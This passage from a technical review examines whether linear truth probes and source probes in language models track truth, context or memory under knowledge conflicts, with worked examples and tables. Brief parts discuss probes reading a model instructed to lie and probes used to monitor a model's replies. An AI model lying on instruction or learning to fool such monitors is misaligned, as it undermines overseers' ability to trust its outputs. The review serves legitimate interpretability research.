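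A document that contradicts the model's memory can turn the vector further than one that agrees with it, but lengthen it less. In Llama's final layer, the relative magnitude was 1.20 for documents that contradicted memory and 1.34 for those that agreed with it.

The "counter-memory" documents come from the GPT-4 part of ConflictQA, so they contradict GPT-4's answers and not necessarily the memory of the models tested. Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their much smaller models may never have learned the relevant facts. They also kept only statements on which a model followed all four instructions. On the counter-memory set, Llama followed its instructions 73% of the time without a document and 51% with one. The excluded statements may be those on which memory or the document had the strongest influence.

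### Does the angle measure truth?

The angle between a single statement's truth vectors with and without the document doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Let *s* be the activation for the supporting answer minus the activation for the refuting one. The truth vector is *s* for a true statement and −*s* for a false one. Changing the statement's label therefore reverses both vectors without changing their lengths or the angle between them.

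Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles, so their curves would be the same if they had assigned the truth labels at random. The curves measure how a document changes the difference between a model being about to support a statement and being about to refute it. That difference includes the wording of the instruction and the choice between "Yes" and "No", and it may also include truth.

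A toy example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the difference between supporting and refuting moves the activation 3 units along one axis, whatever the statement, and truth moves it 1 unit along another. A true statement then has the truth vector (3, 1) and a false one has (−3, 1). If a document completely reverses the truth part, the vectors become (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Each vector turns by only about 37°, because the part that comes from supporting or refuting is three times as large as the truth part.

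Averaging the vectors before measuring the angle would solve the problem. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the instruction parts cancel, leaving (0, 1) without the document and (0, −1) with it, which are 180° apart. Adarsh and colleagues fit difference-of-means probes, which average over statements in a similar way, and these separated true from false answers reasonably well. At the best combination of layer and strength, adding the probes' directions to the activations reversed almost all the answers in three of the four models. The activations evidently contain a usable truth signal, but the published angles don't isolate it.

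The difference in angle between the two kinds of ConflictQA document is more informative than the angles themselves. In both sets, the document supports one of the two instructed answers and contradicts the other, so a clash between document and instruction can't by itself explain why counter-memory documents turn the vector further. The model's memory could explain it, and so could differences in how the documents were written.

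Even a well-isolated angle would need careful interpretation. Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement was correct could turn the truth direction by almost 90 degrees without adding any facts. The ordinary angle may also be the wrong measure for predicting whether a frozen probe will still work. Ying and colleagues predicted how well probes transfer between settings with an R² of at least 0.95, but they used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which accounts for how the activations vary.

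Adarsh and colleagues propose monitoring the angle in systems that retrieve documents, where a large angle in late layers could indicate a conflict between a document and the model's memory. This might help detect conflicts, but it wouldn't show which source was right. The angle was also only weakly related to changes in the probability of the model's answers.

### Bare-fact probes and answers from a passage

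Bao and colleagues tested more directly whether a probe fitted on bare facts can judge answers based on a supplied text. They fitted probes on simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical symbols, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed a passage, a question and an answer.

The first test used 1,000 science questions from the SciQ dataset, each with its correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The second used yes/no questions about passages from the BoolQ dataset, with some answers reversed to balance right and wrong. The third used 998 summaries of news articles, half accurate and half containing claims the article did not support.

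Bao and colleagues report that the probes transferred to all three tasks. Showing the model the answer options or some worked examples generally improved classification accuracy further. The probes' probability estimates were less reliable. In several cases they became less accurate as classification improved, which Bao and colleagues attribute to overconfident probes.

These results could mean that the probes detect agreement with the passage, but they could also come from the model's memory. For example, one SciQ question asks for the name of compounds that accept electrons (oxidants). A model that learned this in training can recognise the right answer without the passage. Running the same questions without their passages would show how much the passages contribute.

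A false passage would help distinguish whether the probe tracks the context or the model's memory. Suppose the passage said that compounds that accept electrons are called antioxidants, and the model answered "antioxidants". The answer would match the passage but be factually wrong, so a high score would suggest that the probe tracks context, and a low score that it tracks memory. But in these tests, answers are labelled correct if they agree with the passage, and none of the passages deliberately contradicts a known fact.

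The news summaries are the best evidence that bare-fact probes respond to context. One says that the golfer Rory McIlroy had moved to within a shot of the leaders after the third round of a tournament. A model is much less likely to have memorized that than a term from school chemistry. But the accurate summaries came from one dataset and the inaccurate ones from another, so differences in style could have helped the probes tell them apart.

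### Combinations that remain untested

The crossed design, which varies memory and context separately, needs cases where each is right and where each is wrong. These experiments cover it unevenly:

| Model's memory | Context | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | EntailmentBank with affirmed premises; SciQ |
| right | wrong | EntailmentBank with denied premises; counter-memory documents |
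| absent | supplies the answer | SNLI; probably the news summaries |
| wrong | right | no separate results |
| wrong | wrong | no separate results |

None of the experiments measured what the tested model answered without the text, so the memory column is partly guesswork. The evidence in the second row is also indirect. A denied premise removes support for a hypothesis without contradicting it, and the angle for counter-memory documents doesn't show whether a false statement has come to look true. A forged entry that names Sydney as Australia's capital states the false claim directly, so a probe could respond to it much more strongly or in a different way.

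Facts that changed after a model's training would work well for the last two rows, because they can be well known and still be wrong in the model's memory. If a model's memory still has Bujumbura as Burundi's political capital, a recent report naming Gitega is an accurate context, and an old encyclopedia entry naming Bujumbura is an inaccurate one that agrees with memory. Both documents would be genuine, so the unnatural style of a forgery couldn't explain any difference between the probe's scores.

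## How models choose between context and memory when they conflict

Conflicts between context and memory are simpler to measure from a model's answers than from its activations, and the answers cover cases that truth-probe experiments have left out. In the standard experiment, researchers ask the model a question with no supporting text and record its answer as the model's memory. They then put a statement that contradicts this answer before the same question, and count how often the model gives the remembered answer, the supplied one or something else.

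### Swapped names and real corrections

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the contradictions. They took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of it with another name. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, for example, now had it declaring war on Taiwan. They measured reliance on memory by the memorisation ratio,

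M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substituted ones. If a model answers "Germany" 20 times in 100, "Taiwan" 60 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25.

A model trained on search queries kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. But much of this apparent memory came from training on the same questions. For the search-query model, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on questions whose answers never appeared there.

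Swapping names can also leave a passage that doesn't quite make sense. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives this as the reason Xie and others got a very different result in 2024, when models followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested cases where the model's memory is wrong and the document is right. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 and then read that he caught cholera. Across six datasets, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of such cases. They were more likely to keep it if it also appeared somewhere in the passage. Llama 2 switched to the right answer 77% of the time on average, but to a new wrong answer 21% of the time.

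### The world-capitals experiment and its replication

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts that state a false capital in one sentence, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital. They paired 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Models gave the remembered capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and used the supplied city less often when that city was common. Among the models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones relied more on memory.

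*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, such as book authors and official languages. Larger models again tended to give the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Perhaps models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly. However, the frequencies came from a general word list, so they may not match those in the models' training data.

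Post-training had no consistent effect on how often models answered from memory. It raised the share of remembered answers by 21 percentage points on average in one set of Ministral models and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't say who wrote the books even without a conflict, so some apparent reliance on context occurred because the models didn't know the answer.

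The wording of the question mattered most. The paper's abstract reports that phrasing alone can shift reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, and its full results include shifts of up to 95. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered city in question-and-answer format. It gave that city 71% of the time when continuing a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time when the sentence began with "Of course". The false statement and the model's weights were the same in all three cases. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without chat formatting, so the figures for chat models may not carry over to ordinary use.

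Unrelated text had large but inconsistent effects. Inserting about 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers matching the false statement from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in a small Ministral model.

Some models also copied a city that the prompt had ruled out. When the prompt stated that the capital was *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still preferred London to the real capital 97% of the time, about as often as when the prompt stated that it was London. In the largest Pythia model, adding "not" cut the preference for the supplied city from 51% to 9%. A small model may therefore give the "context answer" by copying a word without accepting the prompt's claim.

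### Current assistants and the task they are given

Although larger models tend to rely more on memory, even the largest can follow false context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports tests of five assistants on 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the prompt presented the same sentence after the model's answer, as a new source that disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second version, all five models resisted the false sentence more when the fact concerned a popular subject.

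Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. That instruction can't add a fact to a model's weights, so any model that then gave the remembered answer must have had it available all along. The near-total agreement with a lone false sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of the truth. A person given a sentence and then a question about it might also assume they should use the sentence.

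### How the wording of a belief matters

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, July 2026) varies how the false claim is presented, rather than the question. Its test uses 3,462 facts, each contradicted in 19 ways. For example, the prompt might assert that London is the capital of France, attribute the claim to the World Factbook or to the speaker's brother, or present it as a supposition.

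They then asked two yes/no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. A model counted as following the context only if it answered no and then yes, and as following its memory only if it answered yes and then no. Asking both questions guards against models that favour "yes" or "no". The context-following rate is the number of context-following answer pairs divided by the number of pairs that fit either pattern. They tested each model only on facts it answered correctly without the false claim.

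Across 16 models, six kinds of wording ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance:

- speech addressed to a child
- commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France"
- formal language
- appeals to authority
- suppositions
- emotional appeals

Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged claims and rhetorical questions ranked significantly lower. The test compares ranks, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

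These results measure how often a model's answers agree with the context, which doesn't always show what the model believes. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", it may be correct to answer that London is the capital, because the prompt asks for that assumption. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't commit the speaker to the claim, so ignoring it when answering is consistent with reading the sentence correctly.

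Instruction-tuned models generally followed the false claims less than their base versions did, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed them about 18 percentage points more. These results are too mixed to support a general rule that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent claims in its prompt as true, an effect that Schouten and colleagues suggested.

### Attention heads for context and for memory

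Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that determine which answer it gives. They compared each attention head's output with the vectors the model uses to score "Warsaw" and "London" as the next word. The difference between the two scores shows which city the head directly promotes. Some heads consistently promoted the remembered city, and others the supplied one.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, Yu and colleagues reversed the contribution of one "memory head" by multiplying its output by −0.7. The share of answers supplied by the context rose from 26% to 86%, and the share remembered by the model fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising remembered answers only to 50%. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on a dataset with other kinds of fact. Yu and colleagues concluded that the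 head handles geographical information rather than truthfulness in general.

An attention head can also favour the remembered answer by suppressing copying from the prompt, without retrieving the answer itself. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that in GPT-2 small, the heads supporting the true answer mainly attended to the false word in the prompt and lowered that word's score. Disabling two of these heads cut the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

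Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that a head's role can change with the strength of the conflict. They built ParaConflict, a collection of facts contradicted either by a single sentence or by a persuasive paragraph, and switched off individual heads in the small Gemma model. The table shows how this changed the probability of the supplied answer for the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence version:

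| Head switched off (layer, number) | One false sentence | Persuasive false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four heads suppressed the supplied answer in the single-sentence version, but two of them promoted it in the paragraph version. Li and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which one head carries information from both context and memory, and its net effect depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

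The effects of adjusting several heads didn't simply add up either. With a persuasive paragraph in the prompt, adjusting the best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Adjusting the best three raised it to 0.24, but adjusting ten raised it only to 0.14. The context heads and memory heads identified in one kind of conflict are therefore a poor guide to those in another.

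### A single direction that controls the choice

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the mechanism that chooses between context and memory, rather than the heads that promote each answer. They used pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions, one to ignore the context and the other to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow these instructions, then copied the outputs of its attention layers from one prompt in a pair to the other.

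Copying layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to change the answer. When this switched the model from memory to context, the answer given in the context remained improbable until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses before later layers produce the answer.

They then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries this choice. If *u* is a vector of length 1 along the direction and *h* the activation, they removed the existing component along *u* and put a fixed value *c* in its place:

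h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu.

Setting *c* to 6 made the model answer from context, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory, with no instruction in the prompt. A question counted as correct only if both settings produced the intended answer. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with this control and 95% with written instructions. The ordinary chat version of Llama, which had never trained on the task, scored 73% using the same direction, so fine-tuning probably didn't create that direction.

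This is strong evidence that one direction can control the choice. But Minder and colleagues found that direction by optimising it to switch the model's answers, using prompts that specified which source to use. Most real prompts that conflict with the model's memory contain no such instruction, and the model might choose between the sources in another way.

### Do unedited models use such a direction?

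In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (September 2026), Shih, Winnicki and Cao varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. Their prompts asked about the colours of familiar things. A high-authority prompt stated that the grass is definitely purple, and a low-authority prompt mentioned an unverified rumour that it is. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the high-authority version 90% of the time and the low-authority version 14% of the time.

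To find an authority direction, they used prompts in which the context was correct, so that the direction couldn't simply separate true claims from false ones. At each layer, they subtracted the mean low-authority activation from the mean high-authority activation and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction *s*, and the authority value of an activation *h* is *z* = *s·h*.

Adding a large multiple of the direction raised the rate for rumours from 14% to 76%. That shows the direction can push the model's answer, but the push might be unlike anything that happens in normal use. Shih and colleagues therefore exchanged values that the model had produced itself. For each pair of conflict prompts, they gave the low-authority run the value from its high-authority partner:

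h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s.

If the values were −2 for the rumour and 3 for the definite claim, this would add 5 units along *s* and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They also made the reverse exchange. In both cases they edited eight layers in turn, and the model recomputed everything that followed each edit.

Let p_H and p_L be the rates of following context in the two unedited conditions, and p_L←H and p_H←L the rates after the exchanges. The reported measure is

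gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L).

Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. The measure adds the effects of two exchanges, so a complete reversal of behaviour would score 200%. For example, if the rates start at 90% and 10% and the exchanges move them to 63% and 37%, each rate has moved 27 points, or about a third of the 80-point gap, but the gap closure is 68%. On average, one exchange therefore reproduced about 34% of the authority effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

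The direction's advantage over tougher controls also varied by model. In Qwen, its effect was seven times that of the best control built to match the natural variation in activations. The ratio was only 1.2 in Llama, and the advantage in OLMo was marginal. Unedited models seem to use authority information along this direction, but the evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for the other two.

Much of the authority effect must depend on something other than this single direction. In Qwen, exchanging values along four directions instead of one raised the average share of the effect reproduced from 33% to 84%, on questions not used to find the directions. But when Shih and colleagues built new directions from shuffled authority labels, these often worked as well. The extra directions clearly affect which answer the model gives, but there is no good evidence that they represent authority.

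### A readable direction with little effect

The directions also transferred poorly between subjects. Shih and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about what objects are made of. The table gives the gap closure in Qwen for each combination, using values from the task under test:

| Direction learned on | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 9% |
| Materials | 21% | 57% |

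The directions, not the values, caused the poor transfer. Authority values from the colour task closed 68% of the gap on materials when inserted along the direction learned on materials.

The test that matters most for anyone who relies on probes used facts about states and countries. A direction learned on one subject distinguished high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction at any single layer shifted the model's choice by at most 0.038, whereas changing the authority itself shifted it by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states. Editing one layer is a weaker intervention than editing eight, so this doesn't prove that the direction has no influence. Still, an almost perfect AUROC is evidently a poor guide to how much a direction affects the answer.

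### Choosing a source and judging truth

A model can follow a document without treating it as true. If the prompt contains a forged entry naming Sydney as Australia's capital and an instruction to answer only from that entry, "Sydney" is the right response even if the model recalls that the capital is Canberra. Which source the model uses and what it judges to be true are therefore different variables, and a probe that reads the model just before its answer could track either.

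The earlier calculation with memory *M* and context *C* can include this. Let *A* be +1 if a statement matches the answer the model is about to give and −1 if it contradicts it, and suppose the probe's score is

score = *aM* + *bC* + *eA*.

When memory and context agree, the model's answer normally agrees with both, so ordinary data can't separate the weights a probe gives to memory, context and the answer. Suppose those weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the prompt contains the forged entry naming Sydney as the capital. The statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra" then scores 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if the model is about to answer "Canberra", but 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 if it is about to answer "Sydney". The probe's label changes from true to false with the model's answer, even though the probe gives memory twice the weight of context.

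A truth probe is more likely to follow the model's choice of source in later layers. Fouilhé and colleagues translated each layer's activations into predictions of the next word, and the remembered and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The late-layer reversal of Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe fits this pattern, as does the late turn of the truth vector that Adarsh and colleagues measured with some documents. This evidence is indirect because none of the studies of source choice fitted a truth probe.

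A direct test would keep the forged entry and the statement the same and change only the instruction, from "answer from the document" to "answer from your own knowledge". Neither instruction is evidence about Australia's capital, so a probe that tracked the model's view of the facts should give the same score under both. In the example above, the score would change by 0.8. Repeating the test with an accurate entry would show how much of that change came from the instruction's wording alone.

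Varying how authoritative the context sounds would be a less decisive test, because a definite statement is better evidence than a rumour. A model might reasonably become less sure that Canberra is Australia's capital after reading a confidently worded entry that says otherwise, and a good probe of its beliefs would detect that change. The same problem arises when a user makes the false claim.

Reading the probe at an earlier layer could reduce the influence of the coming answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean before about layer 16, where Minder and colleagues located the choice between context and memory. But the truth of harder statements, such as sums, becomes readable only in later layers, so an early probe would miss some of what the model works out. The coming answer should have the most influence on probes that monitor a model's own replies, because a model has no answer to prepare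 at the end of a statement it is only reading.

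## Probes that read the source of an answer instead of its truth

A source probe is a classifier trained on activations to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context. If a truth probe's score changes when a document enters the prompt, a source probe might show whether the model took its answer from that document. Researchers fit the two kinds of probe in the same way and change only the labels:

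| Model's answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Truth label | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", recalled with no document | true | memory |
| "Sydney", misremembered with no document | false | memory |
| "Canberra", taken from an accurate entry | true | context |
| "Sydney", taken from a forged entry | false | context |

Source labels are much harder to obtain than truth labels. Anyone can look up whether "Canberra" is right, but the word doesn't show where the model got it. Researchers therefore design prompts so that the source can be inferred from the answer.

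### Two early results from conflicts

A knowledge conflict is the simplest such design, because the remembered answer and the supplied one differ. But if the model's memory is right and the document is wrong, every answer from memory is true and every answer from context is false, so a probe fitted to source labels could be detecting truth instead.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first looked for a signal that a conflict exists. They gave Llama-3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer, mainly using Longpre and colleagues' swapped-name passages. They fitted logistic regression to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached about 90% around layers 13 and 14.

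A swapped name may make a passage unusual even for a model that has never learned the fact, so the probe could have detected that oddness rather than a conflict. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend across layers in Llama-2-7B on two other collections, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Detecting a conflict also doesn't show which source is right or which one the model will use.

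A second probe used only prompts with a conflict and predicted whether the model's answer would match its memory or the passage. It did best around layers 16 and 17. Zhao and colleagues infer from this that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict. The two probes' separate peaks don't establish that detecting the conflict feeds into the choice, but the location of the second peak agrees with experiments by Minder and colleagues, who could switch a similar model's choice of source by editing layer 16.

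Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used probes to predict whether a model would answer from context or memory across many kinds of fact. They ran the standard conflict experiment, in which the prompt contradicts the model's memory, on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a model's first answer as its memory, even if it was false. For the prompt, they replaced that answer with one to which the model assigned a very low probability, as in "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". They labeled the model's new answer "context" if it repeated the replacement and "memory" if it matched the first answer, and discarded all other cases.

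They sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each probe on a group it had not seen in training. The best probe reached 87% accuracy, using activations from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the words that state the relation ("is a citizen of"). Control probes fitted to the first token of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, performed at chance.

The control shows that the first token alone doesn't predict the source, but that token may contain only part of the subject's name. A probe could therefore still gain accuracy by detecting well-known subjects, because models answered from memory more often when the subject was common in a large collection of training text. The scores also varied with the random choice of examples used to balance the two labels, in some cases with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

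With false memories kept in the data, an answer from memory can be true or false, so an answer's source predicts its truth less well. But an answer copied from the context is still almost always false, because the context contains a deliberately unlikely replacement. Tighidet and colleagues also note that their method leaves out cases in which memory and context agree.

### Training a source probe without conflicts

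*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, by Brink, Boer and Ulmer, avoids conflicts between sources by making only one available at a time. Its dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. A separate language model picks up to three names from each passage, and the model under study tries to supply each name without seeing the passage, given three differently worded prompts. A name counts as known if the model supplies it at least once.

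If the model can produce a name from memory, the pipeline removes every mention of it from the passage, so the answer has to come from memory. If the model can't, the pipeline leaves the name in the passage and removes a different one, so that both kinds of passage have gaps. Each prompt ends with a cue such as "The [description] is called". The pipeline produced 24,000 to 28,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

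The expected answer comes from a real Wikipedia passage in both groups, so source and truth are much less confounded in this design. A probe that read only truth would have little basis for separating the two groups.

The main probe is linear and combines all the layers. If *h*₁ to *h*_L are the activations at each layer, it learns positive weights α₁ to α_L that add up to 1, and applies logistic regression to the blend

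α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L.

On held-out articles, the blended probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 when it read the activation at the first generated token. F1 combines the share of a probe's "memory" predictions that are right with the share of memory answers it identifies, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for memory and context. Using only the final layer gave about 0.84. Reading the last token of the generated name raised the blended probe's score to between 0.94 and 0.96. In Llama, the probe for the first generated token gave most weight to layers around 16, close to where Zhao and colleagues could best predict the choice of source.

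Some of this performance could come from the topic. Classifiers given only the passage text, without activations, scored 0.65 to 0.68. This is partly because the facts a model has learned tend to be about countries and nationalities, while those it hasn't learned tend to be about small towns.

The probe also transferred to conflicts it was not trained on. On the sentences Tighidet and colleagues used, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for probes built by their method. Its accuracy on two standard sets of questions was between 0.92 and 0.996, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because one set always supplied a passage with the answer and the other never supplied a passage. A probe could do well on both just by detecting whether there was a passage.

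### What the AttriWiki probe responds to

In AttriWiki, the answer is in the passage whenever the correct label is context, and absent whenever it is memory. The probe might therefore detect that the prompt contains the answer, whether or not the model used it. It might also detect whether the model knows the fact. Brink and colleagues ran three tests that break up these combinations:

| Data | Model knows the fact | Answer appears in the passage | Passage supports the answer | Result |
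|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, memory | yes | no | no | |
| Training, context | no | yes | yes | |
| Irrelevant passage | yes | no | no | 92% classified as memory |
| Answer appears by chance | presumably | yes | no | 72.4% accuracy |
| Both sources available | yes | yes | yes | 87.1% classified as context |

The first test shows that the probe doesn't label an answer "context" merely because the prompt includes a passage. The last test shows that it doesn't simply detect stored knowledge, since the model had stored these facts too.

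The second test is the hardest. The passage contains the right answer word for word but is about something else, as if a question about Australia's capital came with a paragraph about a ship called HMAS *Canberra*. Accuracy in Llama fell to 72.4%. A small neural network trained on the same data, which had slightly beaten the linear probe on AttriWiki itself, fell to 54.1%. Both had evidently learned to look partly for the answer in the prompt, and the more flexible probe relied on this much more. (In some of these cases the model may really have copied the answer from the unrelated passage, which would make "context" the correct label. Brink and colleagues also did not check that every passage was irrelevant.)

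They interpret the 87.1% as evidence that the models tend to use the context when both sources are available. But there is no independent record of which source the models used in those cases. A probe that partly detects whether the answer appears in the prompt would give a similar result even if the models had recalled many of the answers.

### Wrong sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's output with the correctness of the answers. The model could answer some questions from memory, and these came with a random passage. It could answer the others only from the supplied passage. When memory was the appropriate source but the probe indicated context, errors were up to about 70% more common than when the probe indicated memory. When the passage was the appropriate source but the probe indicated memory, errors were about 30% more common. If 20 of every 100 answers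 with the appropriate source were wrong, these increases would mean 34 and 26 wrong answers per 100.

The first figure is unsurprising, since an answer copied from a random passage will nearly always be wrong. The association also doesn't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, because a difficult question could cause both. Many answers were wrong even though the probe indicated the appropriate source. A model can misread the right document or recall something false, so a source probe is a poor substitute for checking the answer.

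### Comparing runs with and without the document

Source is hardest to identify when the document repeats something the model learned in training. If an accurate entry naming Canberra was in the training text, the model will answer "Canberra" whether it reads the entry or ignores it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, propose a method for such cases called Computational Reality Monitoring, after the human ability to tell perceived events from imagined ones. It runs the model with the document and again without it, then compares the two runs at three levels:

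- **Text**: how far apart the two outputs are in meaning, according to a separate model that turns each text into a vector.
- **Next-word probabilities**: how much the document changes the model's predictions at each step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
- **Activations**: how far the document moves the residual stream at the last token, measured along one direction in each of 10 to 23 layers.

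At the third level, if *h*_c is the activation with the document and *h*₀ the activation without it, the score for a layer is

v·(h_c − h₀),

where *v* is the direction along which these differences vary most. If the document moves an activation from (1, 2) to (4, 3) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (3, 1) and the score is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Logistic regression then combines the scores from all three levels.

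The labels in this study record whether the document was probably in the model's training data, not which source the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues used 250 short Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017 and half from after February 2018. Across nine models, the method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the passage scored 0.55 to 0.60. Dropping the first two levels changed the average AUROC by only 0.003, so almost all the useful information was in the activations.

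Some of that information is available without comparing two runs. A classifier that used only the model's final-layer activations for the passage averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method, though it beat the full method on both Llama models. The scores also warrant some caution, because the paper reports an AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B of 0.778 in its main results and 0.957 in other analyses.

A more serious worry is that older and newer Wikipedia passages mention different events and names. Pairing passages on similar topics preserved most of the signal, but it wouldn't remove every clue to their date. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the method performed no better than chance. Yu, Xing and colleagues say this happened because the two groups of documents came from different collections. This explanation is puzzling, because a difference between collections should make the groups easier to tell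 apart. The method did better on book excerpts, scoring 0.84 to 0.97.

Yu, Xing and colleagues warn that their method does not show where any individual answer came from. It detects an average difference between two groups of documents, and training exposure makes recall possible without guaranteeing it. A model can read an answer from a document even if it saw that document in training. It can also recall a fact while looking at a document it has never seen, such as a news report from last week that mentions a fact about Canberra the model already knows.

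### From a readable source to truth and use

These experiments show that activations contain information related to source. It is tempting to conclude that truth probes pick up this information, but that doesn't follow. Suppose an activation has two parts, *T* for truth (+1 or −1) and *S* for source (+1 for context, −1 for memory). A source probe can read *S* perfectly. One truth probe might have the score *T*, and another the score *T* + 0.5*S*:

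| Answer | *T* | *T* + 0.5*S* |
|---|---|---|
| True, from context | 1 | 1.5 |
| True, from memory | 1 | 0.5 |
| False, from context | −1 | −0.5 |
| False, from memory | −1 | −1.5 |

Both truth probes rank every true answer above every false one, so both have an AUROC of 1.0, but only the second is sensitive to source. The source probe is equally accurate in either case, so a researcher can't use its accuracy to tell which truth probe they have.

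To help settle this, a researcher could apply a frozen truth probe to only the correct answers in AttriWiki and measure how well its scores separate answers drawn from context from those drawn from memory. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the probe ranks the two sources about equally. A value far from 0.5 would mean the source, or something that accompanies it in the dataset, affects the score. None of the four studies fitted a truth probe to its source data.

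A readable signal also need not affect the model's behaviour, as Shih and colleagues found with authority directions. Jayabahu found that the better of two truth probes can even have the weaker effect. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the mixed probe read the secret bit better at layer 32 than the ally-fitted probe did. But adding the mixed probe's direction at various strengths moved the model's answers over a range of only 16 percentage points when the bit was 1, and had no effect when it was 0. The ally-fitted direction moved them over 77 points when the bit was 1. (Even that doesn't show that the model uses the direction to represent truth, because the same push on every trial could simply favour one answer.)

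Yu, Xing and colleagues offer what they call causal evidence for their signal. When they added random noise to blocks of layers, their classifier got worse, with AUROC falling by 0.41 for layers 4 to 8 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This shows that those layers help preserve the signal the classifier reads. To show that the model uses the signal to choose a source, they would have had to change the signal and see the answers change. Noise in the earliest layers also ruined the classifier in all three models they tested, as one would expect, since all later layers depend on them.

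### Reading truth and source together

A truth score and a source score could still be useful together. Suppose that a truth probe follows the model's memory and a source probe works as intended. The model recalls Canberra as Australia's capital in the first four cases, and misremembers it as Sydney in the last:

| Prompt | Answer | Truth score | Source score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate entry | "Canberra" | high | context |
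| Forged entry naming Sydney | "Sydney" | low | context |
| No entry | "Canberra" | high | memory |
| No entry, instruction to lie | "Sydney" | low | probably memory |
| Forged entry naming Sydney; the model misremembers Sydney | "Sydney" | high | context |

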